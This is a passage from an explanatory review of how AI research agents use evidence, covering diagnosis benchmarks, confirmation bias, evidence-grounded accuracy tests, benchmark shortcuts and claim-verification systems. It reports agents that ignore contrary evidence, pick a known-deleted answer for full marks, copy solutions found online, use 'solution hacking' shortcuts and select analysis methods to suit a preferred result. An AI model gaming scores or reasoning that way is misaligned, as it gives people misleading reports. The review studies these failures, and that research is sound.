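| DeepSeek V3 | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

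The first column shows that the models could find the decisive result in a long record. Their accuracy fell when they had to work out for themselves what result to expect from each fault. Some did hardly better than chance, since guessing between two faults would be right about half the time. In the example with genes A and B, such a model would find that boosting A left the stress index at 0.80 but would not infer that the index should have fallen if A were the stuck gene.

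This step is difficult because the agent can measure only the system it has. To test a rival explanation, it needs a causal model that predicts how the same network would behave with a different fault. Unlike the models that Vashishtha and colleagues trained, the agent does not get the equations in advance.

Qwen 3.5's results do not fully fit this explanation. It named the right fault in 77% of records without any suggestions but chose correctly between two faults in only 53%. A model that can find the right answer among dozens of possible faults should be able to pick it from a pair, so the two-fault test may also measure something else, such as how easily a plausible wrong answer distracts a model. The models also had to keep their answers short, which may have prevented longer calculations. Qwen's 77% shows that most records contained enough information to identify the fault, since a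 guess would rarely be right.

The table also suggests that poor experiments explain more of the failures than Gogleva and colleagues conclude. Almost all the records came from Claude Opus 4.6. When GPT-4o read them, its accuracy rose from 9% to 37%, and Qwen's rose from 26% to 77%. Answering one question about a finished record may be easier than running a whole investigation, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by only three points. The weaker models therefore probably lost a lot of accuracy by collecting worse evidence, as well as by misreading it.

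### Testing a suspect in both directions

Agents diagnosed the fault correctly in 71% of the sessions in which they tested the true cause in both directions, by raising its activity in one experiment and lowering it in another. They were correct in 4% of the sessions in which they tested it in only one direction, and in none of the sessions in which they didn't test it.

Testing in both directions could help an agent interpret its results. If gene A is stuck low, blocking it changes nothing, but boosting it returns the stress index to normal. An agent that saw only the first result might dismiss A, but seeing both would draw its attention to the gene.

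But this association does not show that testing in both directions causes better diagnoses. As Gogleva and colleagues point out, an agent that already suspects the right gene may test it more thoroughly. Faulty signals also contribute to the difference. Agents can switch signals on but not off, so sessions with a faulty signal could never count as testing the cause in both directions, and agents almost never diagnosed those faults. A fairer test would leave out these sessions and tell a random half of the agents to test their main suspects in both directions.

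The results also come from models that newer ones have overtaken. In ACED-REPAIR, which used different systems, most of GPT-6 Astra's successful repairs came with an acceptable explanation of the cause. The exact LUCA scores may also change, because its developers have since fixed simulator errors that affected some results.

### Unused evidence in eight scientific domains

Agents also can't use real scientific knowledge in LUCA, because its genes are invented. Ríos-García and colleagues used more realistic tasks, such as identifying molecules from spectra, identifying metal ions in a solution and operating an atomic force microscope. They examined the agents' reasoning in a sample of 626 records.

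Claude Sonnet 4.5 converted each record into a graph. It first labelled the parts of the record as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements or commitments to an answer, then drew arrows between them, for example from a hypothesis to the experiment that tested it, or from a result to the judgement it informed. Software searched the graphs for particular patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test counted as an untested claim, and a result that informed nothing counted as unused evidence.

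Agents left evidence unused in 68% of the records and claims untested in 53%. They revised a hypothesis in response to contrary evidence in only 26%, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in 7%. In one spectroscopy task, an agent simulated the spectrum of its proposed molecule and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote that the molecule could not be right, then dismissed the difference as a simulation error and submitted the same molecule.

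That agent clearly ignored important evidence, but the 68% figure includes much less serious cases. Every tool response counted as evidence, and a single unused response put the whole record in this category. Longer investigations have more chances to include one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally the most successful model, made the most tool calls and left evidence unused in 81% of its records, compared with 35% for the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B. The measure is therefore a poor guide to which model reasons better.

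The annotation method may also have missed some uses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each record in sections of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a link between a result and a much later conclusion. It was also told to leave out any arrow it was unsure about. In a check of 25 records, human experts agreed with 95.7% of its annotations. But agreement with the arrows it drew is little help in judging how many it left out, and evidence counts as unused when an arrow is missing. The appendix also gives inconsistent rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 88% in one place and 81% in another.

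#### The model or the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds will not solve these problems. They tested each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, then estimated statistically how much these and other factors contributed to success. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the subject and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%.

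These percentages depend on what the researchers compared. The three models differed greatly in ability, while both scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model requested a tool. One had the model write its reasoning and tool requests as a single text, and the other used a structured format. Yet when the task was to build models of catalyst surfaces, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0% with the single-text scaffold and 100% with the structured one. The low average therefore does not show that scaffolds are unimportant, especially as the study did not include more elaborate ones. In ACED-REPAIR, GPT-6 Astra did better when the scaffold let it see its full history.

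#### Starting from another agent's work

In a further experiment, agents started with part of an earlier run that had either succeeded or failed. The software replayed the earlier agent's reasoning and tool calls, either for the first one or two steps or for all but the last one or two.

On a machine-learning task, agents did better when given just one or two steps of a successful run. On spectroscopy and ion identification, early steps helped little or not at all, and success rose sharply only when agents received almost the whole run. When agents received almost all of a failed run on these two tasks, their success rate fell to 12% or less.

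Ríos-García and colleagues interpret the harm as evidence that earlier mistakes strongly influence an agent's later reasoning. This is plausible, but on ion identification the new agent may also have had too little of the sample left to correct the mistake, because each sample is limited and the software repeated every experiment from the failed run. The experiment measured only whether agents succeeded, so it cannot show whether those that received good reasoning then used evidence any better.

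Some newer systems, including *EvoSCM* (2026) and the protocol in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), try to change how agents handle evidence by making them record their hypotheses and revise them after each result.

### Confirmation bias

An agent may also fail because it looks mainly for evidence that supports its current hypothesis. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called confirmation bias, since an experiment by Peter Wason in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Someone who guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried 8, 10, 12 would be told "yes", but that set fits both the guess and the real rule. Trying 1, 2, 3 would reveal the mistake, because the answer would still be "yes" even though the set doesn't fit the guess.

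Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, adapted this game for eleven language models and gave each up to 45 attempts. They counted how many of a model's tests conflicted with its current guess and how many fitted it. Qwen3-32B with reasoning chose a conflicting test about one time in eight and found the rule in 41% of games. Gemini 2.5 Pro, now an old model, chose one about 40% of the time and found the rule in 73% of games.

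Models that chose more conflicting tests generally succeeded more often, but other abilities also mattered. When Qwen3-32B could reason before answering, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% even though it chose far fewer conflicting tests.

Simple instructions helped some models. One prompt asked the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite. Another asked it to find two rules, one for sets that fit and one for those that do not. Average success among the six models that reasoned before answering rose from 42% to 56%. Results for the other five improved slightly with the first prompt and declined slightly with the second.

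Training could produce a similar improvement without the prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on tests that it had chosen while following the first prompt. The model then also did better at identifying which objects activate a machine, a task that psychologists use to study causal reasoning in children. It solved 60% of a set of competition maths problems within five retries, up from 33% before the training.

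Choosing tests that fit a hypothesis is sometimes reasonable, because such a test can still disprove it. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) describes the distinction that psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha drew in 1987 between tests that people expect to succeed and tests that they expect to fail. If someone guessed "increasing numbers" and the real rule were "even numbers increasing by two", 1, 5, 9 would fit the guess but disprove it. The hidden rules in the language-model study were mostly broad, which makes tests that conflict with the hypothesis especially useful.

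Most of the LUCA agents, by contrast, already had discriminating results, so a prompt to look for counterexamples might not have helped them use those results. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examined a problem closer to theirs. Its agents investigated simple equations, and they tended to settle on a hypothesis early and interpret later evidence as support for it. They also often changed several variables at once, which made it hard to tell which one had caused the result.

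More recent results suggest that confirmation bias varies widely between models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports effects of 42 and 43.5 percentage points for two versions of GPT-5.6, but no detectable effect for Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Opus 5.

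## Do correct answers come from the data?

The agents that blamed the wrong gene in LUCA lost points for it, but when an agent neglects its evidence and still answers correctly, its score doesn't show the problem. In one test, an agent using Claude Opus 5.5 was asked which of four genes marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a human tendon dataset. The correct answer was PECAM1, but researchers had deleted it from the data. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing, chose it anyway as "the only option left" and got full marks.

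An agent can reach a correct answer by analysing the data, by remembering it from training or by ruling out the other options. Zhang and Li (2026) ran the tendon test in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, a study of how often correct answers depend on the data. Most of their questions come from BAISBench, a benchmark that supplies readings of gene activity in individual cells. GPT-4o drafted BAISBench's 193 multiple-choice questions from the conclusions of 41 published studies, and a human expert revised them (Luo, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking AI scientists for omics data–driven biological discovery*). A model's training data may therefore include the answers.

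### What a single run cannot show

Zhang and Li argue that no score computed from a single run can establish that an agent's answer is grounded in the evidence. Their proof uses two hypothetical agents. Both open the tendon data, run the same code, find that PECAM1 is the gene most specific to endothelial cells and answer "PECAM1". If another gene had been the most specific, one agent would have changed its answer and the other would still have said PECAM1. Their records on the original data are identical, so any method that scores only those records must give both agents the same score. Distinguishing them requires running them on changed data.

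The argument applies however carefully an evaluator reads the agent's code and notes. A single run cannot establish that an answer came from the data, though it can rule this out, for example if the agent never opened the files.

### Removing and reversing the evidence

Zhang and Li's method has four steps:

1. For each question, they choose in advance a statistic that determines which answer the data support. For the tendon question, it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells.
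2. They make three edited versions of the data. The first only shuffles and renames things, so the evidence is preserved. The second withdraws the evidence, for instance by deleting PECAM1. The third reverses it, for instance by swapping the readings of PECAM1 and PAX7, so that PAX7 now appears to mark endothelial cells.
3. They recompute the statistic on every version to check that each edit had the intended effect.
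4. They run the same agent on every version, with the same prompt and no internet access.

The edits must leave no other clues. During development, one agent detected a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then passed every version, including the original, through the same software to remove such traces.

Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs that meet three conditions:

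- The agent answers correctly on the original data.
- When the evidence is gone, it changes its answer or states that the data do not support one.
- When the evidence is reversed, it gives the answer that the edited data support.

On the tendon question, all 16 runs were correct on the original data and on the shuffled version. The other two versions separated them:

| Model | Runs | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | Meets all three conditions |
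|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, with a warning that the data do not support an answer | PAX7 | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PAX7 | No |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | No |

Ordinary accuracy on this question is 100%, but EGA is 3 out of 16, or 19%.

### Results on 18 questions

Across 18 BAISBench questions, the Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate with only the question and some background. Their EGA was 41%. Shuffling and renaming hardly ever changed an answer, so random variation between runs does not explain the low EGA.

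| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate model but had the highest EGA. Part of its lead comes from a generous scoring rule, which counts an agent as responding to the evidence if it switches from the right option to a wrong one after the evidence disappears. Under a stricter rule that requires the agent to say that the data do not support an answer, every agent scored between 17% and 28%.

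EGA can also fail an answer that an agent inferred from the data. When PECAM1 is missing, an agent can check the other three genes in the data, find that none of them marks endothelial cells, and conclude that the answer must be PECAM1. This inference is sound if one of the four options must be correct, but it fails the second condition unless the agent also adds a warning. The 41% therefore probably understates how often the agents used the data.

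The sample is also small. Only 22 of the 193 questions could be decided by a single statistic, and Zhang and Li dropped four of those, leaving 18. They ran each model three times per question. For Claude Opus 5.5, the 95% confidence interval for how often it followed reversed evidence is 39% to 80%.

The 18 questions may also be unusually easy to answer from memory. Six of them ask about marker genes, which are textbook knowledge, and the Claude agents got 96% of those right without data.

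### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it can't analyse the data well enough to detect the change, or because it prefers what it already knows. To distinguish the two, Zhang and Li took ten questions about genes and replaced each gene's name with a meaningless code, both in the data and in the text. This left the readings unchanged but made it much harder to use prior knowledge. The results for the Claude agents were:

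| | Real gene names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without data | 87% | 27% |
| Accuracy with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently do the analysis, since they remained accurate without the names and followed almost every reversal. With the real names, they often disregarded evidence they could read. The two GPT-5.6 models showed the same pattern.

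The codes did not remove all prior knowledge. The models still recognised one study from its background description, but leaving it out made little difference. EGA stayed well below 93% partly because agents kept choosing the deleted gene by elimination. One agent explained that it had chosen a gene because that gene was "not in the dataset".

### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A biologist who found PECAM1 active in muscle stem cells instead of endothelial cells would probably suspect a labelling mistake before doubting well-established biology. Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned this way about RHO, a gene normally active in the eye's rod cells. When the edited data showed it active in cone cells, the agent concluded that the RHO column "looks mis-annotated" and answered "rods". EGA counts this as a failure, although the agent was right that the data were wrong.

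Zhang and Li accept that treating a surprising measurement as an error can be good practice. They reply that the agents do this only for evidence against the expected answer, and that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also had trouble with reversals that look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. They followed 67% of these, compared with 61% of all reversals.

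The silence about conflicts is the stronger reply, because a scientist who rejects a measurement should say so. The 67% is less convincing. It averages seven questions, and the agents followed every reversal on four, two thirds on one and none on two. Zhang and Li note that two of the seven questions allow a second defensible analysis. Without those two, the average is 80%, which suggests that the agents respond to most biologically plausible changes.

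The wording of some questions also favours the original answer. The tendon question asks which marker "was used" to identify endothelial cells, and editing a file does not change what the original researchers used. The experiment with codes cannot resolve the dispute, because hiding the names removes both good and bad reasons for distrust.

#### Changing the method to suit the result

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) offers a better way to separate reasonable distrust from bias. Four agents analysed 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. Yang kept the numbers the same but labelled the exposure as COVID-19 vaccination, "exposure X" or alcohol. In the main version, the exposure was harmful, and three of the four agents consistently concluded this for alcohol but not for the vaccine.

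This difference alone could be reasonable, because strong prior evidence that a vaccine is safe should make an analyst more sceptical of one dataset that suggests otherwise. But prior evidence does not justify changing the method to get a preferred result. The records included follow-up visits and medication use, both measured after the exposure. As with the blood-pressure drug, adjusting for them gives the wrong answer. It hid the harm in the main version and made a harmless exposure look harmful in a second version.

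When the exposure was labelled as a vaccine, Claude Opus 4.8 chose this faulty adjustment in 66% of runs where adjusting hid a real harm and in none where adjusting created a false one. For GLM-5.2, the figures were 72% and 0%. If the agents had believed that vaccine data require this adjustment, they should have used it in both versions. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning suggestive. It does not apply to every model, since GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the faulty adjustment for its final answer.

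Clearer instructions helped GLM-5.2. It recognised the vaccine's harm in 12% of runs with the original prompt and in 46% when the prompt stated which effect to estimate and which measurements came after the exposure. It recognised alcohol's harm in every run.

A user can also deliberately introduce bias. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given the same data and question often reached opposite conclusions when told to adopt opposing beliefs.

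#### Agents that followed the data

Agents do sometimes reject a false belief. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the light they produce in a simulated detector. In five runs, the prompt wrongly stated that electrons produce a larger share of early light. The agent's simulations showed the opposite, and it rejected the statement all five times. This is an easier test than the one with swapped genes, because a sentence in a prompt may have less influence than something a model learned in training.

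In one of those five runs, the agent then chose a different measure and defended it with claims that its own tables contradicted. Across 28 runs with three models, Eulig found seven in which an agent reached a result that looked right but gave an explanation that its data did not support. An answer can therefore come from the data even when the agent misunderstands why it is correct.

Tools can also reduce the influence of a model's prior knowledge. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) changed one or two numbers in real tables so that they contradicted familiar facts. Models sometimes answered with the real-world value, but giving them tools corrected most of these errors in tests of 20 claims each. The errors that persisted involved the populations of countries, which models know especially well.

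### Why scores and judges reward the original answer

BAISBench compares each answer with a fixed key, so after PECAM1 and PAX7 were swapped in the data, the eleven runs that still answered PECAM1 got full marks and the five that followed the data got none. Zhang and Li summarise this with the flip AUC, the probability that a run that followed the reversed evidence scores higher than one that did not, with ties counting as half. The BAISBench score had a flip AUC of 0.11, whereas a good evaluator would have one close to 1 and random scoring would give 0.5.

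Language models that judged the agents' work did no better. They saw a shortened record of each analysis, including any statement that evidence was missing, but they also saw the original answer key and mostly graded against it. The flip AUC was 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures do not mean that ordinary BAISBench scores are wrong nine times out of ten, because a fixed answer key is bound to be wrong after someone reverses the data. But Zhang and Li also dropped four of their 22 candidate questions because even the original data did not support the official answer. In one, the gene in question was missing from the files. In another, a different option fitted the data better, so an agent that followed the data would score lower than one that remembered the paper.

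Zhang and Li tested three repairs:

- **An "insufficient data" option.** When the evidence was missing, the share of credit that agents still received for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. Accuracy on the original data did not suffer. The option did little for reversed evidence, where the credit fell only from 30% to 21%, because the data do support an answer in that case.
- **Different instructions for the judges.** Zhang and Li told the judges that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its answer. This raised the flip AUC to 0.83 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges still gave too much credit when the evidence was missing, and no human experts checked their grades.
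- **Checking whether the answer changes correctly.** In one synthetic genetics problem, swapping the patient and control samples should change the sign of the result. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it, while the true values were 2.40 and −2.40. The official score was zero both times because the estimates were too far off. This repair gives credit for following the data, but it does not show that the estimate is accurate. It also needs an edit with an exactly known effect, which was possible for only four of the ten public problems in that benchmark.

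### Shortcuts in other science benchmarks

The problem extends beyond BAISBench. In *DSGym*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on three data-analysis benchmarks without the data files. Performance fell by 86.8% on DAEval, but by only 44.4% on DiscoveryBench and 40.5% on QRData, which tests statistical and causal reasoning. Nie and colleagues then removed every question that at least three of five leading models could answer without the files.

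Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026), in *HeurekaBench*, likewise removed questions that language models could answer from their training alone. Such filtering makes a benchmark harder to pass from memory, but it has to be repeated as models learn more, and it may not identify the questions on which agents ignore evidence. In Zhang and Li's study, agents followed reversed evidence in 62% of runs where they had also answered correctly without data and in 57% of the others. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) goes further by changing the published analyses on which its tasks are based, so that remembering the original result is less useful.

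An agent with internet access may be able to look up an answer instead of remembering it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) examined records from 15 agent benchmarks. It flagged 331 of 494 runs (67%) on one benchmark, Frontier Science, mainly because the agent had found the solution in the source paper and copied it.

Having the correct answer available can also hide differences between models. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) gave small models general-knowledge questions with a document containing either the correct answer or a similar but wrong one. Scores were 19 to 26 percentage points higher with the correct answer. Without these documents, a larger model beat a smaller one by five points, but the lead disappeared when both had the correct answer.

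#### Correct answers by the wrong method

Questions that require a calculation or a proof allow other shortcuts. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) defines "solution hacking" as reaching a correct answer by guessing, searching or recalling a formula at the step the question was meant to test. A panel of language models flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The last figure was 26.3% when only the strongest current model from each family was counted.

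Among answers marked correct on the harder problems, the panel flagged from 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 44.1% (GPT-4.1, a much older model) as shortcuts. Ren and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the panel missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that human experts had found, while wrongly flagging 32 of 190 sound solutions. However, they had deliberately filled the sample used for this comparison with suspected shortcuts. At the same error rates, the panel would overstate the share of shortcuts wherever the true share was below about 30%.

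Some flagged solutions still give correct answers. In one example, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It estimated their size, tested nearby numbers and found six that worked. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the model searched instead of deriving the answer. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so checking the product proves that the answer is correct. The solution is little evidence of the model's skill in number theory, but a scientist who needed the six primes could rely on it.

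Ren and colleagues also told three models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline questions. Under the strictest prompt, the models declined 22.5% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of answers that were both correct and free of flagged shortcuts fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Most of the drop in accuracy therefore came from answers that the panel considered shortcuts, but the prompt also reduced the number of sound solutions.

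## How do systems link each claim to its evidence?

Most scientific claims are harder to check than arithmetic, so developers have built systems that record an evidence chain for each claim. Some record only the papers they used, while others keep the history of every hypothesis they considered.

### Retrieval and citation

A language model that writes references from memory may cite papers that do not exist. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches a database and puts relevant passages or notes into the model's prompt. The model then writes from these and attaches a reference to each claim. Anthropic describes one such system, which the neuroscientist Jérôme Lecoq of the Allen Institute built with the company's Claude Science software. Its agents read thousands of papers and stored each paper's central claim and main numerical result in a database. They then wrote a review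 article from these entries, section by section.

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system of the same name that carries out computing research and writes papers about it. The system starts from two to four papers on a topic and follows their references and citations through Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, to collect 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A language model grades the candidates for relevance and keeps about 500. Agents read up to 100 papers in full and take notes, which the system turns into a research brief. Every reference in the finished paper comes from a database record.

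Retrieval should prevent invented references, but a real paper may still not support the claim attached to it. ScientistOne uses a language model to check whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. That check can miss a limitation that appears only in the main text, and Meng and colleagues leave a comparison with the full text to future work. Retrieval also provides no evidence for a system's claims about its own experiments.

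### The Chain-of-Evidence standard

Meng and colleagues propose Chain-of-Evidence, a standard that also covers a system's own experiments. It requires every claim to lead, through a recorded chain, to a source that supports it. It specifies what finished research must contain but lets developers decide how to produce it. It applies equally to papers written by people. The table shows the four types of claim the standard covers and how ScientistOne's Claim Verifier checks each one.

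| Type of claim | Example | Where the chain must lead | ScientistOne's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | An earlier study found a cheaper method | A real paper whose content matches the description | A language model compares the sentence with the abstract |
| Numerical | The method scores 618.08 | A recorded output, such as a line in a log | Software compares the two numbers |
| Methodological | The program tries the cheapest routes first | The code that does this | The verifier compares the wording with the experiment log |
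| Conclusion | The method beats human experts | Other claims that imply it through checkable reasoning | None of its own |

ScientistOne's checks do not meet the standard for methods and conclusions. A log and a paper can match because both contain the same wrong description of the code. Meng and colleagues list checking conclusions as an open problem.

#### Following one number

Cloudcast is a benchmark task in which a program has to find cheap ways of sending data through cloud networks. ScientistOne's best program scored 618.08, where lower is better, and the human experts' score was 626.24. A claim about the program's score would pass through these steps:

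1. The agent that developed the program records the score of 618.08 in its experiment log.
2. A language model reads the log, the code and the research brief, then drafts an outline of the paper. It adds a tag to the claim that names the log file and line number.
3. Ordinary software checks that the tagged source exists and that the number matches the best run's score. It also checks whether the experts' 626.24 comes from the research brief, and if not, labels it as an estimate.
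4. A language model acts as a critic and looks for problems that the software cannot detect, such as an unfair comparison or an exaggerated conclusion.
5. A language model rewrites the outline to fix the problems from steps 3 and 4. The system can go through steps 3 to 5 twice, and it abandons the draft if too few claims have support.
6. A language model writes the paper one section at a time and tags each sentence that contains a number or a citation.
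7. The Claim Verifier looks for the number within three lines of the tagged log line. A language model then corrects or deletes any sentence that failed and removes the tags.

Step 7 is needed because a model can introduce errors when it turns the outline into prose, for example by rounding a number badly. However, the verifier accepts any number within 5% of the logged one. For Cloudcast, 5% is about 31 points, while the lead over the human experts is about 8. A sentence that gave the score as 630, which is worse than the experts' score, would pass. The stricter check in step 3 applies only to the outline.

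Across 15 papers, the verifier found 639 numerical claims and matched 627 of them (98%) to the log. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, including one where the verifier treated the memory size of an "80GB GPU" as an experimental result. Meng and colleagues found at most four real mismatches, so ScientistOne seldom miscopies a number by much. The verifier is less useful for exaggerations such as "near-optimal", which contain no number to compare.

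Because the system removes the tags at the end, a reader also needs the records of the run to follow the chain.

In July 2026, Google presented the system again as the Science One Framework, which it calls an experimental prototype. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026) divides the standard into completeness, meaning that every claim has a recorded chain, and correctness, meaning that each chain supports its claim. Software can check completeness by looking for missing tags, but checking correctness often takes judgement. Meng and Pfister describe a read-only record of all evaluation results, which should stop later stages from altering a score. When a claim goes beyond its evidence, the system now restates it more cautiously, whereas the original design could also delete it.

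### Recording how beliefs change

ScientistOne's tags link a claim to a result, but they do not show which other explanations the system considered or why it rejected them. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* introduces the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which records both. The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with the probability that it is true. To change the probability, the agent must attach a piece of evidence and explain the change. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above and refuted only at 20% or below. If it can't test a hypothesis further, it must set the hypothesis aside and give a reason.

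Nobody can overwrite an entry in the registry. Each new entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so any later tampering would leave a mismatch.

In one trial, an agent using GPT-5.5 investigated how a simulation arranges the atoms in a family of crystals that contain two different metals. The agent first gave a 45% probability to the idea that the metals could alternate in a regular pattern because of differences in size or bonding, even if they had the same charge. Two tests raised this to 83%. The probability of a textbook explanation based on the metals' electrons fell from 50% to 14%. The registry shows which evidence caused each change.

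An agent with the same model and computational tools but without the protocol spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. With the protocol, the agent recorded a change of belief after 78% of pieces of evidence. This shows that the agent used the registry, but not that it reasoned better, because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs and the study did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

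The agent also chooses each new probability itself, whereas in A-CBO a program calculated it. It certifies its own computational evidence as trustworthy, too. One of the LUCA agents that misread a result could therefore follow every rule and still produce an orderly record of its mistake. No hypothesis that started above 70% ended below 50%, which may mean the agent judged them well or didn't test them hard enough. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* suggests having programs or a separate agent check the evidence.

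### Repairing a broken chain

In *EviGraph*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) use the evidence chain to decide what an agent should do next. Their system stores a project as a graph with six types of item: the problem, a gap in earlier research, a hypothesis, an experiment, a finding and a claim. A language model inspects the links between items. If it finds a weak item, the system replaces that item and everything that depends on it. The system restores an earlier version if the repair creates more weak items or breaks a sound chain. It starts writing the paper only when every remaining claim has a valid chain.

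In one project, EviGraph had to find a simple way to classify short texts. It identified the needless complexity of existing classifiers as the gap, but then proposed a hypothesis about the model's attention patterns. The experiment ran without errors, so a system that checked only whether each stage had finished would have continued. EviGraph detected that the hypothesis did not address the gap and replaced the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim.

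Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other systems that used the same language model:

| System | Claims that the project's evidence supports | Reported numbers that match the records |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27.0% | 53.0% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.2% |

NanoResearch reported its numbers most accurately but had the lowest share of supported claims. A system can copy results correctly and still draw conclusions that do not follow from them.

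EviGraph's 37.9% seems low for a system that requires a valid chain for every claim. Ren and colleagues explain that a language model extracts the claims from the finished paper, including broad or implied ones that are hard to trace, so the rate is probably an underestimate. The writing stage may also add claims not in the graph. The comparison between systems is more informative than the absolute rate, but it doesn't show that the graph caused the improvement, because EviGraph also runs small pilot experiments to choose its hypotheses and Ren and colleagues did not test the system with individual parts removed.

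Even a complete evidence chain for every published claim would not show what an agent left out. Suppose an agent compares 20 useless drugs with a placebo and reports only the one that passed a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The chain for that claim could be complete, but readers would need to know about the other 19 drugs to see that the result was probably luck. *ResearchLoop* (2026) describes a system that, for this kind of reason, keeps failed reproductions and rejected claims in the project's record.

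### Reopening old claims

A claim may also lose its support after publication. For example, a new release of a molecular biology database can correct an entry that an earlier analysis relied on. *ClaimGarden* presents a system that links each claim to specific versions of its evidence. When a database, paper or laboratory measurement changes, the system rechecks the claim and applies a fixed policy to decide its new status. That status determines whether the claim can go into a manuscript and whether the agent has more work to do.

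ClaimGarden records who or what judged a claim, on what evidence and under which policy, so that people who disagree can find the judgement they dispute. Its developers say it "does not certify truth". In a demonstration on protein structures, new evidence led the system to narrow a claim about how many structures were available, and it blocked a claim that treated a predicted structure as an experimental one.

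### Proofs that software can check

Mathematics allows a much stronger evidence chain. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes both the theorem and the proof as code. The software then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results, and anyone with the files can repeat the check. As Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains, the author has to spell out even trivial steps that a proof written for people would skip.

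On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a matrix, the determinant and the permanent. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger matrices, both combine many such products, but the permanent has only plus signs. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but Valiant conjectured that no fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

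The AI systems proved this. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports Anthropic's result that the number of operations for an n × n matrix is at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), where c is a positive constant and n is large. This equals n^(c(log n)^(1/3)), which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n because its exponent keeps growing. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, points out that the Lean versions certify the proofs to a higher standard than journals normally require.

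*黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Anthropic's Lean proof has 73,000 lines and OpenAI's has 440,000. Lean has checked the reasoning in those lines, so a person does not need to. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the file is the one that mathematicians meant. Someone still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, and make sure that nobody has changed a definition or added an assumption.

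For example, suppose someone accidentally defined "calculation" to allow only addition. No such calculation could produce a product like ad, so it would be easy to prove that none computes the permanent. Lean would accept the proof, but the theorem would not answer Valiant's question.

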